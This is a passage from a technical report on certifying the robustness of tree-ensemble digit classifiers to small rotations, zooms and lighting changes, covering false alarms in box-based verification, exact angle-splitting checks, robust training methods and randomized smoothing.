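The first conclusion follows only if we count every failed box as a failure of the model. The second needs a comparison with models trained without augmentation. Engstrom and colleagues made that comparison, but this paper doesn't, so we can't tell whether augmentation raised the trees' robustness from almost nothing to 40.89% or made no difference.

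The augmentation also included only some of the changes that the check covers. The added digits were rotated but, as far as the paper describes, had no lighting changes, and no training image contained the independent pixel changes that the box allows. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani suggest adding images with both kinds of change, but their later work gives some reason to doubt that this would help. *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) reports, from verifying models before and after training, that training tree ensembles on inputs designed to fool them made them easier to fool. That work concerns network intrusions rather than images, so the effect on rotated digits remains an open question.

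### Running time and smaller zoom ranges

Checking all 10,000 images took less than a second for 17 of the 24 models. These times almost certainly don't include building the boxes, which takes about 10 million rotations for the digits. The paper does not report how long that step took.

For boosted models, the time rises steeply with the number of trees. Going from 15 to 20 trees multiplied it by about 12 in both case studies. If that factor held for every five trees added (a rough extrapolation), a boosted letter model with 30 trees would take about 11 hours. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani did not run VoTE in parallel. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani measured a 26.5-fold speedup on 32 cores, which at this rate would allow six or seven more trees in the same time.

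Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani also checked the largest boosted letter model with zoom ranges of ±2%, ±4%, ±6%, ±8% and ±10%. Robustness fell and running time rose as the range widened. They attribute both trends to the growing number of pixels that change, and give the values only in a graph.

Robustness was bound to fall because, apart from slight differences in the sampled zoom factors, the box for ±4% contains the box for ±2%. Any letter that is robust throughout the larger box is therefore also robust throughout the smaller one, so only the steepness of the fall is informative. The longer running time was less predictable, since a larger box also contains more counterexamples for the verifier to find.

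### What is still missing

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani did not check translation, and they checked rotation in only one direction, although they had rotated the training images both ways. Their largest models have 20 trees of depth 5, and they concede that readers might consider the ensembles trivial. They used only 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* covers rotation, scaling, shearing and translation for neural networks, and includes the colour images of CIFAR10.

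No independent replication seems to exist, and Colaco's publication list at Linköping University shows no follow-up. The closest recent work found for this report is *Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees* (2026), which trains a tree ensemble once and tests it on MNIST silhouettes rotated by up to 60 degrees in either direction. The ensemble predicts the length of a digit's outline rather than its label, so the paper does not test the 2023 results.

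Anyone repeating the experiments would have to rebuild part of the software. Törnblom's *VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles)* provides the verifier's code and a script for the vehicle-collision study, but its description lists no extension for rotated or scaled images. The box-building step is short enough to rewrite from the pseudocode, but the trained ensembles are harder to reproduce without the missing settings.

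## Why a failed check need not mean a failing rotation

Most of the boxes in the 2023 experiments failed, but some of these failures may be false alarms. The rotated versions of a digit differ only in angle, so they form a curve among all possible images. Almost all the images in each box lie off that curve.

### How a false alarm arises

In an example made up for this report, pixel a brightens steadily from 0 to 10 as the angle grows, while pixel b darkens from 10 to 0. The ensemble changes its label only if both pixels are above 6. No rotation brings both above 6, because the two values always add up to 10. But the box contains the image (7, 7), so the check fails.

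Cutting the range of angles in half and giving each half its own box removes the false alarm.

| Angles covered | Pixel a | Pixel b | Can both exceed 6 in the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole range | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | Yes |
| First half | 0 to 5 | 5 to 10 | No |
| Second half | 5 to 10 | 0 to 5 | No |

Using more pieces does not always help. With three equal pieces, both pixels range from 3.3 to 6.7 in the middle box, which fails the check because it contains (6.5, 6.5). A piece always passes if each pixel changes by at most 2 grey levels within it.

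The white bar from earlier behaves similarly. By this report's calculation, the two pixels at its edges in row 5 add up to between 255 and 261 at every angle from 0 to 10 degrees. In the box, their sum can be anything from 0 to 510. A tree that tests whether both pixels are above 150 can therefore cause a false alarm.

A false alarm can become a real failure when lighting also varies. If each pixel may brighten by up to 3 grey levels, the image halfway through the rotation can change from (5, 5) to (8, 8), which changes the label.

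### What the published failures establish

Images in the box may not resemble the original digit even when two of its corners do, because an image in the box can be dark at one pixel and bright at the next. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani conclude that the images between their "first" and "last" images resemble the digit because those two images, which are corners of the box, both do. These corners also need not be rotations of the digit.

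A box that passes the check covers the real rotations, at least for the digits, if part of the lighting offsets is reserved for the angles between the samples. The published robustness is therefore a lower bound on robustness to real rotation. Accuracy is an upper bound, because the range includes the unrotated digit. For the boosted digit model with the highest published robustness, the true figure is between 40.89% and 79.56%. The difference is the model's published fragility, which is therefore the share of images for which the experiment did not settle robustness to real rotation.

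Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani conclude that tree ensembles "perform spectacularly poorly" under these changes. Failed checks alone don't establish this, but it may still be true. If each pixel in one of their barely visible counterexamples is at most 2 grey levels darker or 3 brighter than in the original, the ensemble really does fail under the stated lighting changes, with a rotation of 0 degrees.

### Testing a counterexample

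One can test directly whether a rotation could produce a given counterexample. This procedure is this report's own and uses the 1,001 rotated copies:

1. Compare the counterexample with each rotated copy, pixel by pixel.
2. If every pixel is at most 2 grey levels darker or 3 brighter than in one of the copies, the counterexample is real.
3. If at least one pixel misses this range by more than about 0.6 grey levels (the margin for angles between the samples) in every copy, no angle can produce the counterexample.
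4. Otherwise, repeat the comparison with more closely spaced angles.

The comparison should include only pixels that affect the result. A verifier can give any value in the box to a pixel that no tree tests, which could make a real failure look impossible. It is safer to compare the whole failing region, meaning all images in the box that reach the same leaves as the counterexample.

VoTE stops at the first counterexample it finds. Even if no rotation can produce that image, the box may contain another counterexample that a rotation can produce, so the digit may still be misclassified when rotated.

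### An upper bound from the rotated copies

Running the classifier on the rotated copies gives a better upper bound than accuracy. A digit counts towards this bound only if the classifier labels all 1,001 copies correctly. Engstrom and colleagues measured the same kind of bound for neural networks, as worst-on-the-grid accuracy. The failures found this way are all real, but the test can miss failures between the sampled angles.

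The gap between the two bounds would show how much of the problem comes from the box. Suppose the copies gave an upper bound of 43% for the model with a robustness of 40.89%. Nearly all the failed digits would then have a rotated copy that the model mislabels, so the model really would be failing on rotation. An upper bound of 78% would mean that the model handles the sampled rotations well, and that most failures come from lighting, unreal pixel combinations or angles between the samples.

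Placing a small box around each rotated copy, from 2 grey levels below each pixel to 3 above, can separate lighting from the other two causes. If the check fails on one of these boxes, the failure is real, because every image in the box is a real rotation with an allowed change of light.

Small boxes can also improve the lower bound. Widening them by about 0.6 grey levels on each side makes them together cover every angle from 0 to 10 degrees with the full lighting range. If all 1,001 widened boxes pass, the digit is proved stable. A digit remains undecided only if all the original small boxes pass and at least one widened box fails, which should be rare.

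This takes many more checks, but they run quickly for small models. At the average speed in the 2023 experiments, checking 1,001 boxes for each of the 10,000 digits would take about four minutes for the boosted model with 5 trees of depth 5, and about 47 hours for the one with 20 trees. Small boxes save time by leaving fewer splits undecided, but more of them will pass, and a pass requires a complete search.

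### Cutting the range into pieces

Verifiers for neural networks routinely split the range of the transformation parameter into pieces. Cohen and colleagues certified 98 of 100 rotated MNIST images with pieces of 1 degree, but only 86 with pieces of 6 degrees. The network labelled 98 of these images correctly without rotation, so at least 12 of the 14 failures with the wider pieces were false alarms.

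Splitting the rotation range into smaller pieces also helped more than using better-shaped bounds. With 6-degree pieces, piecewise linear bounds certified 91 images, five more than the simpler sloping lines of Cohen and colleagues, but took 28.3 seconds per image. With 1-degree pieces, the simpler lines certified 98 images and took 0.40 seconds per image. Hardware may explain part of the speed difference, because the figures for the piecewise linear bounds come from the earlier publication.

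Splitting helped less with plain intervals. Cohen and colleagues ran the interval method of Yang and colleagues on a CIFAR10 network not trained for that method, with rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction.

| Method | Piece (degrees) | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.002 | 6% | 0.57 s |
| Intervals | 0.0002 | 19% | 5.39 s |
| Intervals | 0.00002 | 23% | 44.4 s |
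| Intervals | 0.000002 | 23% | 443 s |
| Sloping lines | 1 | 65% | 1.90 s |

Splitting should help tree ensembles more, because VoTE and Silva lose no precision inside a box. As the pieces shrink, each box gets closer to the set of images that a single angle and the lighting offsets can produce.

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani used one box for all 10 degrees. A program could instead start with that box and divide it only where necessary (this report's suggestion):

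1. Check the box for the current range. If it passes, this range is finished.
2. If it fails, rotate the image to the middle angle and check the small lighting box around it. If that box fails too, the failure is real and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, cut the range in half and repeat for both halves.

If every piece passes, the classifier is stable over the whole range. But the search may never finish if two pixels cross their thresholds at the same angle. In the two-pixel example, suppose the label changed only when both pixels were above 5. No rotation puts both above 5, but every box whose range spans the midpoint contains an image where both are slightly above 5. Only a cut exactly at the midpoint solves the problem.

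### Linking the pixels to the angle

A verifier can also rule out impossible combinations by keeping the angle as a variable. Before their work on Veritas, Devos, Meert and Davis described a suitable framework in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (2020). It translates the trees into a logical formula for an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying both logical conditions and arithmetic constraints. The user can add variables and linear constraints to the formula.

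They allow for background knowledge, meaning rules that all realistic inputs obey. They warn that inputs breaking these rules can distort the results, because the solver may combine tree paths that are logically possible but never occur together in practice. False alarms about rotation arise this way when the background knowledge omits the rule that all pixels share one angle.

The two-pixel example needs only an extra variable t between 0 and 10 and the constraints a = t and b = 10 − t. For both pixels to exceed 6, t would have to be above 6 and below 4. The solver finds this contradiction without any splitting.

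A pixel's value can be bounded between two straight lines even though it does not change linearly with the rotation angle θ. For the white bar and angles from 0 to 6 degrees, by this report's calculation, the left pixel stays within 5 grey levels of 37θ and the right pixel within 5 of 255 − 37θ. If brightening can add up to 3 more grey levels, the left pixel can exceed 150 only when θ is above 3.8, and the right pixel only when θ is below 3.1. Both can't exceed 150 at the same angle, so the bounds rule out this false alarm.

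Only pixels that the trees test need such constraints, at most 25 for a CatBoost model with 5 trees of depth 5. The sloping lines that neural-network researchers compute could then be used without reducing them to intervals. A mixed-integer solver could take the same constraints, and *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* uses this kind of constraint for neural networks. Some false alarms may remain, because each pixel's value can still vary freely between its two lines.

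### Listing every distinct image

If an image can take only finitely many forms under rotation, a program can classify them all. Pei, Cao and colleagues built VeriVis on this idea (*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, 2017). The tool moves each pixel to the nearest grid position without blending neighbours, so a pixel's position changes only at certain critical angles. Every angle between two critical angles gives the same image as one of them.

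For a 224 × 224 image and rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, VeriVis has to check at most 95,496 angles. This took about 12 minutes per image on VGG-19, a large network. VeriVis doesn't use the model's internals, so it would work for tree ensembles too. Every failure it finds is an actual transformed image. Such failures were common in a test of ten images on another network, VGG-16, which gave a different label at an average of 8,783 angles per image.

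The number of critical angles falls quickly as images get smaller. By this report's estimate, a 28 × 28 digit rotated by 0 to 10 degrees has only about 480 distinct versions under this rule. A small box check on each version would give an exact answer, even if every pixel had its own lighting offset.

That result would not apply to the 2023 method, whose bilinear interpolation changes pixel values gradually. Even with values rounded to whole grey levels, a digit could take up to half a million forms, by this report's estimate. But most of the gradual changes make no difference to trees.

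### An exact check for one parameter

A tree's output changes only when a pixel crosses a threshold, so a program needs to examine only the angles where this happens. The method that follows is this report's own. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) describes the closest published method found, which is for neural networks. That method divides a straight line between two inputs into pieces on which the network is a linear function plus a constant. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network, it revealed a stretch of "strong left" advice that sampling had missed. Rotation traces a curve, not a straight line, but trees are simpler than networks because they only compare pixels with thresholds.

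For rotation without lighting changes, the method has four steps:

1. For each split, find the angles at which the pixel's source point enters a new square of four neighbouring pixels.
2. Within each square, find the angles at which the pixel's value equals the threshold. The value is a combination of cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and a constant, which leads to an equation of degree four with at most four solutions.
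3. Sort the solutions for all splits. Between two neighbouring solutions, no split changes its result, so the label is constant.
4. Classify one rotated image from each segment between solutions, and the image at each solution.

The images at the exact angles where a pixel's value equals its threshold need their own check, because one pixel may rise past its threshold at the same angle where another falls past its own. At that angle, both values are "at most" their thresholds, but just before and just after it, only one is.

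In the two-pixel example, pixel b crosses 6 at t = 4 and pixel a at t = 6. Classifying one image from each of the three segments, plus the two images at the crossings, proves that the label never changes.

Twenty trees of depth 5 have at most 620 splits. Over 10 degrees, even the outermost source point passes through at most seven squares, so each split has at most 28 solutions, for a total of at most 17,360 angles. The actual number should be far smaller, because most pixels cross a given threshold once or not at all.

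Lighting offsets add a third state, undecided, in which a split sends some images in the small lighting box one way and the rest the other way. A split's state changes where the pixel's value equals the threshold minus 3 or the threshold plus 2, so there are twice as many equations. Between neighbouring solutions, every split keeps its state and the small boxes at all angles reach the same combinations of leaves, so one small box check decides the whole segment.

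The table gives upper limits for one digit. The times use the average speed of the 2023 checks, so they are only rough.

| 20 trees of depth 5 | Random forest | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Different splits | 620 | 100 |
| Angles without lighting changes | 17,360 | 2,800 |
| Angles with lighting offsets | 34,720 | 5,600 |
| Small box checks | 69,441 | 11,201 |
| Time | 13 s | 3 min |

Scaling is simpler because each square gives a quadratic equation with at most two solutions. For zoom factors from −10% to +10%, this halves the number of solutions per split to 14.

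For the result to count as a proof, the program must enclose the solutions rigorously. A rounding error could put two crossings in the wrong order, or make the program miss an angle where a pixel's value only just reaches a threshold and turns back. Interval arithmetic can enclose each solution in a tiny range of angles. The program would then check a box for each range, as it does when splitting. A false alarm could still occur, but only within these ranges.

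The method needs much more computation with two geometric parameters, such as rotation and zoom together. Each split then changes its result along curves in the plane of angles and zoom factors, instead of at separate points. Even if these were 620 straight lines, they could divide the plane into 192,511 regions, and with three parameters there could be tens of millions. Curves can cross more than once, which allows even more regions, and finding them all is much harder than sorting a list of angles. For combined changes, splitting the ranges into small boxes is probably more practical.

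## Changing the classifier so that it can be certified

The checks so far apply to an ensemble that is already trained, but a designer who can still choose the classifier has other options. Robust training grows trees that rely less on pixels that can change. Large-spread ensembles keep the trees' thresholds far enough apart that a verifier can check each tree separately. Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly changed copies of an image and certifies the majority vote. The works described here tried robust training and large-spread ensembles on trees, but only against small independent changes to each input value. Smoothing has been applied to image transformations, but with neural networks.

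### Choosing splits by their worst case

An ordinary training program grows a tree by picking the split that best separates the labels. A common measure is the Gini impurity, which for a group of images with two labels is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the labels. It is 0 if all images have the same label and 0.5 for an even mix. For each possible split, the program averages the impurity of the two sides, weighted by their size, and it picks the split with the lowest average.

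Robust training calculates the same measure after an imaginary attacker has moved images across the threshold to worsen it as much as possible. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) presented the first general framework for training trees this way, to its authors' knowledge. Vos and Verwer (2020) sped up the calculation with the GROOT algorithm in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*.

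In an example made up for this report, the program has ten images of the digit 2 and ten of the digit 7, and can split them on pixel P or pixel Q. For six of the images, the value of P is so close to the threshold that a permitted change can move it to the other side.

| | Split on P | Split on Q |
|---|---|---|
| Left side | nine 2s, one 7 | eight 2s, two 7s |
| Right side | one 2, nine 7s | two 2s, eight 7s |
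| Ordinary impurity | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Images that can cross | three 2s from the left, three 7s from the right | none |
| Left side, worst case | six 2s, four 7s | eight 2s, two 7s |
| Right side, worst case | four 2s, six 7s | two 2s, eight 7s |
| Worst-case impurity | 0.48 | 0.32 |

Ordinary training picks P and robust training picks Q. GROOT finds the worst case without trying every combination of moves. Vos and Verwer prove that the impurity is highest when both sides have the same mix of labels, and they give a formula for the nearest such point. Here, an equal mix would take eight crossings, but only six images can cross, so in the worst case all six do. GROOT then sends each image to the side where the attacker put it and repeats the procedure on each side.

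An earlier algorithm, Treant (2020), lets the user describe the attacker with rules that each change one input value and use part of a budget. It is more flexible but much slower. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) attributes the slowness to the iterative solver that Treant runs for each split. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) adapted boosting instead, so that each new tree improves the robustness of the ensemble as well as its accuracy.

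Vos and Verwer compared single trees of depth 4 on fourteen tabular datasets, with an attacker who could change every input value by up to 0.1. GROOT and Treant both raised the average accuracy under attack by about 21% over ordinary trees, and GROOT ran about 100 times faster than Treant. On a collection of spam emails, GROOT raised accuracy under attack from 34.0% to 87.4%. Ordinary trees did just as well on two of the datasets, because the useful input values were already far apart.

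For images, the best evidence in the works covered so far comes from Chen and colleagues' measurements on MNIST. Robust training raised the average change that a boosted model could withstand from about 2.8 grey levels per pixel to about 67. This is more than enough for the lighting offsets, but a rotation can change a pixel at the edge of a stroke by 255 grey levels.

### Giving each image its own intervals

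GROOT lets the user set separate limits for each input value, such as 2 grey levels down and 3 up, but applies the same limits to every training image. Shared limits fit the lighting offsets exactly but fit rotation very badly. Rotation may move a stroke over a black pixel in one digit and turn it white, while the same pixel stays black in another digit. A limit that covers both digits has to be about 255 for most pixels near the middle of the frame. Every image could then cross every threshold on these pixels, so the attacker could always leave both sides of a split with the same mix of labels.

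Treant's rules can have preconditions, so the permitted change can depend on a pixel's current value. This is not enough either, because the two black pixels in the example have the same value, and how each can change depends on whether there is a stroke nearby.

By this report's reasoning, GROOT would need only a small modification. The algorithm scores a split by counting which images stay on each side and which can cross, however those counts are obtained. For each training image, the program could compute one interval per pixel from rotated copies, as Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani do for test images. An image can cross a threshold if the threshold lies inside that image's interval for the pixel. The candidate thresholds would be the original values and the ends of the intervals, at most three per image, which is also GROOT's current maximum.

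Storing the intervals for the 60,000 original MNIST training images takes about 94 million numbers. Computing them at 1,001 angles takes 60 million rotations, six times as many as for the test set. The program only needs to compute them once, however many trees it grows.

Two difficulties would remain. GROOT handles only two labels, so ten digits would need ten classifiers, each separating one digit from the rest. Training on intervals for the full 10 degrees would also train the trees against all the unreal pixel combinations in the box, so the program might reject pixels that work well on real rotations.

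### What training on rotation intervals did for neural networks

Yang and colleagues dealt with the second difficulty by training on small ranges. Their method, Certified Geometric Training, is the closest precedent for training trees on rotation intervals. It processes the training images in small batches:

1. Pick a random angle from the full range.
2. Compute one interval per pixel for a small range around that angle.
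3. Pass the intervals through the network to find the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for every other label.
4. Adjust the network to reduce a weighted sum of two errors, one for the image rotated by the chosen angle and one for the worst-case scores from step 3.

The angle changes from batch to batch, so training eventually covers the whole range. The table compares the results with DeepG's, the verifier by Balunović and colleagues, on networks trained with augmentation and adversarial examples. DeepG was so slow that its figures cover only 100 images, while the others cover 10,000.

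| Images and changes | Accuracy, earlier training (%) | Accuracy, new training (%) | Certified, earlier method (%) | Certified, new method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 99.1 | 99.1 | 86.0 | 94.2 |
| MNIST, shifts of ±2 pixels both ways | 99.1 | 99.2 | 77.0 | 89.8 |
| MNIST, scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 34.0 | 92.6 |
| CIFAR10, rotation ±10° | 71.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 | 63.2 |

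The gain is largest for the combination of scaling, rotation and lighting changes, which the published tree method leaves out. On CIFAR10, the new method certified 65% of the 100 images that DeepG was tested on, which matches DeepG's result. On MNIST, Cohen and colleagues later certified a similar share for the ±30° range with a more precise verifier, so special training is not the only way to get such results.

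The method made a bigger difference for a network that steers a car. For camera images rotated by up to 2 degrees either way, the certified range of steering angles for an ordinarily trained network was 180 degrees wide on average, which guarantees nothing. The new training narrowed the average range to 5.43 degrees and slightly reduced the average steering error, from 6.07 to 5.36 degrees.

Yang and colleagues also tried existing methods that train against a uniform limit per pixel, but these performed worse. If the same is true for trees, running GROOT with one limit for all images would miss much of the benefit.

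The fourth step doesn't carry over directly to trees, because a program can't adjust a split gradually the way it adjusts a network's weights. But small random ranges would work with the modified version of GROOT. The pixel next to the white bar in row 5 varies across the whole grey scale over 10 degrees, but across only about 37 grey levels within a range of 1 degree. The designer could then certify the trees by cutting the 10 degrees into pieces of that size.

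### What robust training costs

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, measured the efficiency of training and verification on six datasets, none of them images. For each dataset, they set the size of the permitted change so that it could make about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct answers wrong. They then tuned every method for accuracy both with and without an attack. The table shows medians for two datasets, one of fraud records and one of radar signals.

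| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Ordinary forest | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.32 s |
| Fraud | GROOT forest | 0.77 | 0.76 | 2.51 s |
| Fraud | Andriushchenko and Hein | 0.78 | 0.78 | 2,823 s |
| Fraud | Treant forest | No result | No result | Over the time limit |
| Radar | Ordinary forest | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.15 s |
| Radar | GROOT forest | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.53 s |
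| Radar | Andriushchenko and Hein | 0.92 | 0.90 | 36.4 s |
| Radar | Treant forest | 0.91 | 0.88 | 2,905 s |

GROOT trains in a few seconds and gives most of the benefit, but verifying its forests took 10 to 100 times longer than training them. This matters because the designer has to verify the model after every change of settings to see whether the change helped. On three of the six datasets, an ordinary forest or boosted model tuned for robustness was competitive with specially trained models.

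The boosted version of the 2019 framework brought no improvement in these tests, and Gerlach and colleagues don't know why. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* had reported consistent and substantial gains.

Gerlach and colleagues also found boosted models about ten times faster to verify than forests. In the 2023 image experiments, the largest forests were faster to verify than the largest boosted models. The two studies used different verifiers and data, and Gerlach and colleagues let the number and depth of trees differ between methods, so neither result shows which kind is generally easier to verify.

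### Ensembles whose trees a verifier can check separately

Gerlach and colleagues write that nobody has designed a training method for low verification time. In fact, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, had done so two years earlier. Verification is hard in general because the worst leaves of different trees may contradict each other. Their large-spread ensembles rule out such contradictions by keeping thresholds apart. If every pixel may change by up to k, the condition is

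|v − v′| > 2k

for any two thresholds v and v′ on the same pixel in different trees. The argument for changes limited only per pixel goes as follows:

1. A pixel with value p can take any value from p − k to p + k, a range of width 2k.
2. Two thresholds more than 2k apart can't both lie in this range, so the change to this pixel can affect the tests of at most one tree.
3. The changes that push one tree to its worst leaf therefore leave the paths through all the other trees as they were.
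4. All these changes can be made to the same image, which then reaches the worst leaf of every tree at once.

The verifier only has to find the worst reachable leaf in each tree and add up the scores. The toy ensemble from the first section is an example (the calculation is this report's). Its trees share only the second pixel, with thresholds at 150 and 60, so the condition holds for any k below 45. In the box where x₁ runs from 90 to 110 and x₂ from 50 to 70, the lowest scores for A are 0.4 in Tree 1 and 0.3 in Tree 2. Their average is 0.35, and the image (110, 70) gets that score. VoTE's first quick estimate gave the same lower bound but didn't show whether any image reached it.

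The original version takes a majority vote among the trees. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues extend the idea to boosting, where the check takes time proportional to the number of nodes. They prove that the problem remains NP-hard if the attacker has a limit on the total change across all pixels, because the attacker must then choose which trees to target. A box limits each pixel separately, so the fast check still applies.

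Ordinary training almost never produces such ensembles. In the forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained, any two trees broke the condition. Their program therefore trains more trees than needed, picks those with the fewest conflicts and pushes the conflicting thresholds apart. The boosting version blocks all thresholds too close to those of earlier trees, so it may run out of splits and have to stop early.

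The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly on MNIST. In a test of telling 2s from 6s, with 101 trees of depth 6 and k = 0.015 (about 3.8 grey levels), both the ordinary and the large-spread forest labelled 99% of images correctly. The large-spread forest was robust on 94% of images. The ordinary forest was robust on between 62% and 72%; Calzavara and colleagues could not give an exact figure because they could not verify every image. With a limit of 60 seconds per image, Silva took 14,448 seconds on the ordinary forest and left 190 images unsolved. The special verifier, CARVE, took 129 seconds on the large-spread forest and solved every image.

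For boosted models on MNIST, the special verifier was no longer faster. Silva took 1 to 4 seconds to check 500 images on ordinary models, while the special verifier took 3 to 13 seconds on large-spread models of the same size. Calzavara and colleagues cannot clearly explain why Silva did so well there.

### Whether the condition survives a rotation

Neither work tested image transformations. The largest change they allowed on MNIST was k = 0.03, which requires thresholds about 15 grey levels apart. By this report's reasoning, for a box with a different interval for each pixel, the condition becomes that no pixel's interval contains thresholds from two different trees. If a stroke can sweep across a pixel, the interval covers the whole grey scale and contains every threshold, so only one tree may use that pixel.

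An ensemble can still meet this condition if every tree gets its own set of pixels. Calzavara and colleagues mention this as the simplest way to satisfy their original condition. The 784 pixels are enough for 20 CatBoost trees of depth 5, which test at most 100 of them. But with 101 trees, each would get only seven or eight pixels. Calzavara and colleagues divided the pixels among groups of trees rather than single trees, and warn that too many groups may lower accuracy because each group uses only part of the image.

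Even then, the ensemble would make the check faster but would not remove the false alarms that come from the box. Slow checks did not cause the low robustness in 2023.

Speed does matter when the verifier checks a separate small box around each of the 1,001 rotated copies, as the previous section suggested. Every interval in these boxes is only 5 grey levels wide, or 6.2 with the margin for angles between the samples. An ensemble trained for k = 0.015 has thresholds more than 7.6 grey levels apart, so it meets the condition in all 1,001 boxes. At CARVE's average speed in the test above, checking them would take about 31 seconds per digit for 101 trees. No digit could take hours, because verification time grows only slightly faster than the size of the ensemble.

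This combination is this report's suggestion, and it would need some adaptation for ten labels. It looks more promising than training for one large box because Calzavara and colleagues have already achieved the required spacing on MNIST digits without losing accuracy.

### Voting over randomly rotated copies

Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier with a smoothed classifier, which rotates the input by many random angles, labels each copy with the original classifier, and returns the most frequent label. The method uses only the original classifier's labels, so it works for a tree ensemble of any size.

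Suppose the random angles follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Label A gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B. If rotations simply add up, the vote stays the same for every rotation of the input by less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 10°, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 12.8 degrees.

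The case of a single angle shows where the formula comes from. Rotating the input by θ shifts the bell curve of random angles by θ, while the label at each total angle stays the same. In the worst case, all the angles with label A lie on one side of a cut-off. If A gets 90% of the votes, this cut-off is 12.8 degrees from the centre of the curve. Shifting the curve by 12.8 degrees towards the cut-off puts the centre there, and A's share falls to one half.

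In practice, the program estimates p_A from a sample. If it samples 1,000 copies and all get label A, it can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to about 24.6 degrees for σ = 10° (this report's arithmetic). Yang and colleagues reject such certificates for safety-critical uses because, at that confidence level, one image in a thousand may receive a false certificate.

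The certificate also applies to the vote, not the original ensemble, so a device that relies on it has to rotate and classify every input many times. Trees are fast enough for this, but the designer gives up the simple structure that was the reason for using them.

### Why rotations do not add up

The formula assumes that rotating an image by 4 degrees and then by 3 gives the same result as rotating it once by 7. Interpolation breaks this assumption because it blurs the image each time. The effect is easiest to see in a half-pixel shift, but it also occurs with rotation (the numbers are this report's own).

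| Row of pixels | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted once by one pixel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Shifted twice by half a pixel | 0 | 0 | 63.75 | 127.5 | 63.75 |

A split at 150 on the fourth pixel sends the two shifted versions down different branches. The smoothed classifier rotates an input that has already been rotated, so it votes on images that have been blurred twice, and the bell-curve argument no longer holds exactly.

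For neural networks, Fischer and colleagues (2020) bounded the interpolation error and added a second layer of random noise, on the pixel values, to account for it. For rotation, *TSS* adds random noise only to the pixel values and not to the angle, which gives a certified distance around an image. It then samples many angles within the range. If the certified distance around each sampled copy covers the angles up to the next one, the whole range is certified. This method resembles the margin derived earlier for the pixel intervals, except that it limits the total difference between two images instead of the difference at each pixel.

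With this approach, *TSS* certified 30.4% of images on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. None of the works covered here certifies images of that size with a deterministic method. The largest images Yang and colleagues used came from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where they certified 12.8% for rotations of up to 5 degrees. They add that even recent smoothing methods mostly handle one transformation at a time.

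### Computing the vote exactly

By this report's reasoning, the program could compute the vote on rotated copies without sampling when the classifier is made of trees. The label of a rotated image changes only at a finite number of angles, which the exact check in the previous section finds. The share of votes for each label is then the area under the bell curve over the ranges of angles with that label. This removes the sampling uncertainty but doesn't solve the problem of double interpolation.

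Horváth and colleagues (2022) computed the vote exactly for a different kind of noise and a simpler ensemble, made of decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. The noise changes each pixel independently and each stump tests one pixel, so stumps on different pixels vary independently. A program can therefore work out the distribution of their total score by combining the pixels one at a time. Calzavara and colleagues point out that the resulting guarantees are deterministic but don't extend to deeper trees.

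Random rotation would remove this independence. Suppose two stumps on different pixels favour A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. If the noise on each pixel is independent, the probability that both favour A is 0.72. If one random angle controls both pixels, it can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8, depending on which angles affect which pixel.

The certificates of Horváth and colleagues cover changes of limited total size (ℓp changes), not rotations, but they could replace the sampled vote in the *TSS* approach, giving stump ensembles a deterministic certificate for rotation. In this report's estimate for an MNIST digit, each certificate would have to cover a change of up to 3.6 grey levels in each of the 784 pixels, 3 for lighting and 0.6 for the angles between the samples. On the 0 to 1 scale, that is a Euclidean distance of about 0.40. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, or 64 grey levels,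 the correct label would need at least 94.3% of the vote at each of the 1,001 sampled angles. Whether stumps can recognise digits that reliably under so much noise is an open question.

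## What a passed check allows one to claim

Suppose the image is a handwritten 7, one of the 4,089 digits that the most robust model of 2023 labelled correctly and whose boxes passed. Written out in full, its certificate would be:

> The boosted ensemble in this file (5 trees of depth 5), computed in exact arithmetic, gives the label 7 to every image made from this 28 × 28 digit in two steps. The first step rotates the digit about its centre by 0 to 10 degrees in the tested direction, with bilinear interpolation and black outside the frame. The second step darkens each pixel by up to 1.4 grey levels or brightens it by up to 2.4.

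The wording is this report's own. The lighting range is narrower than the published offsets to allow for angles that fall between the sampled ones.

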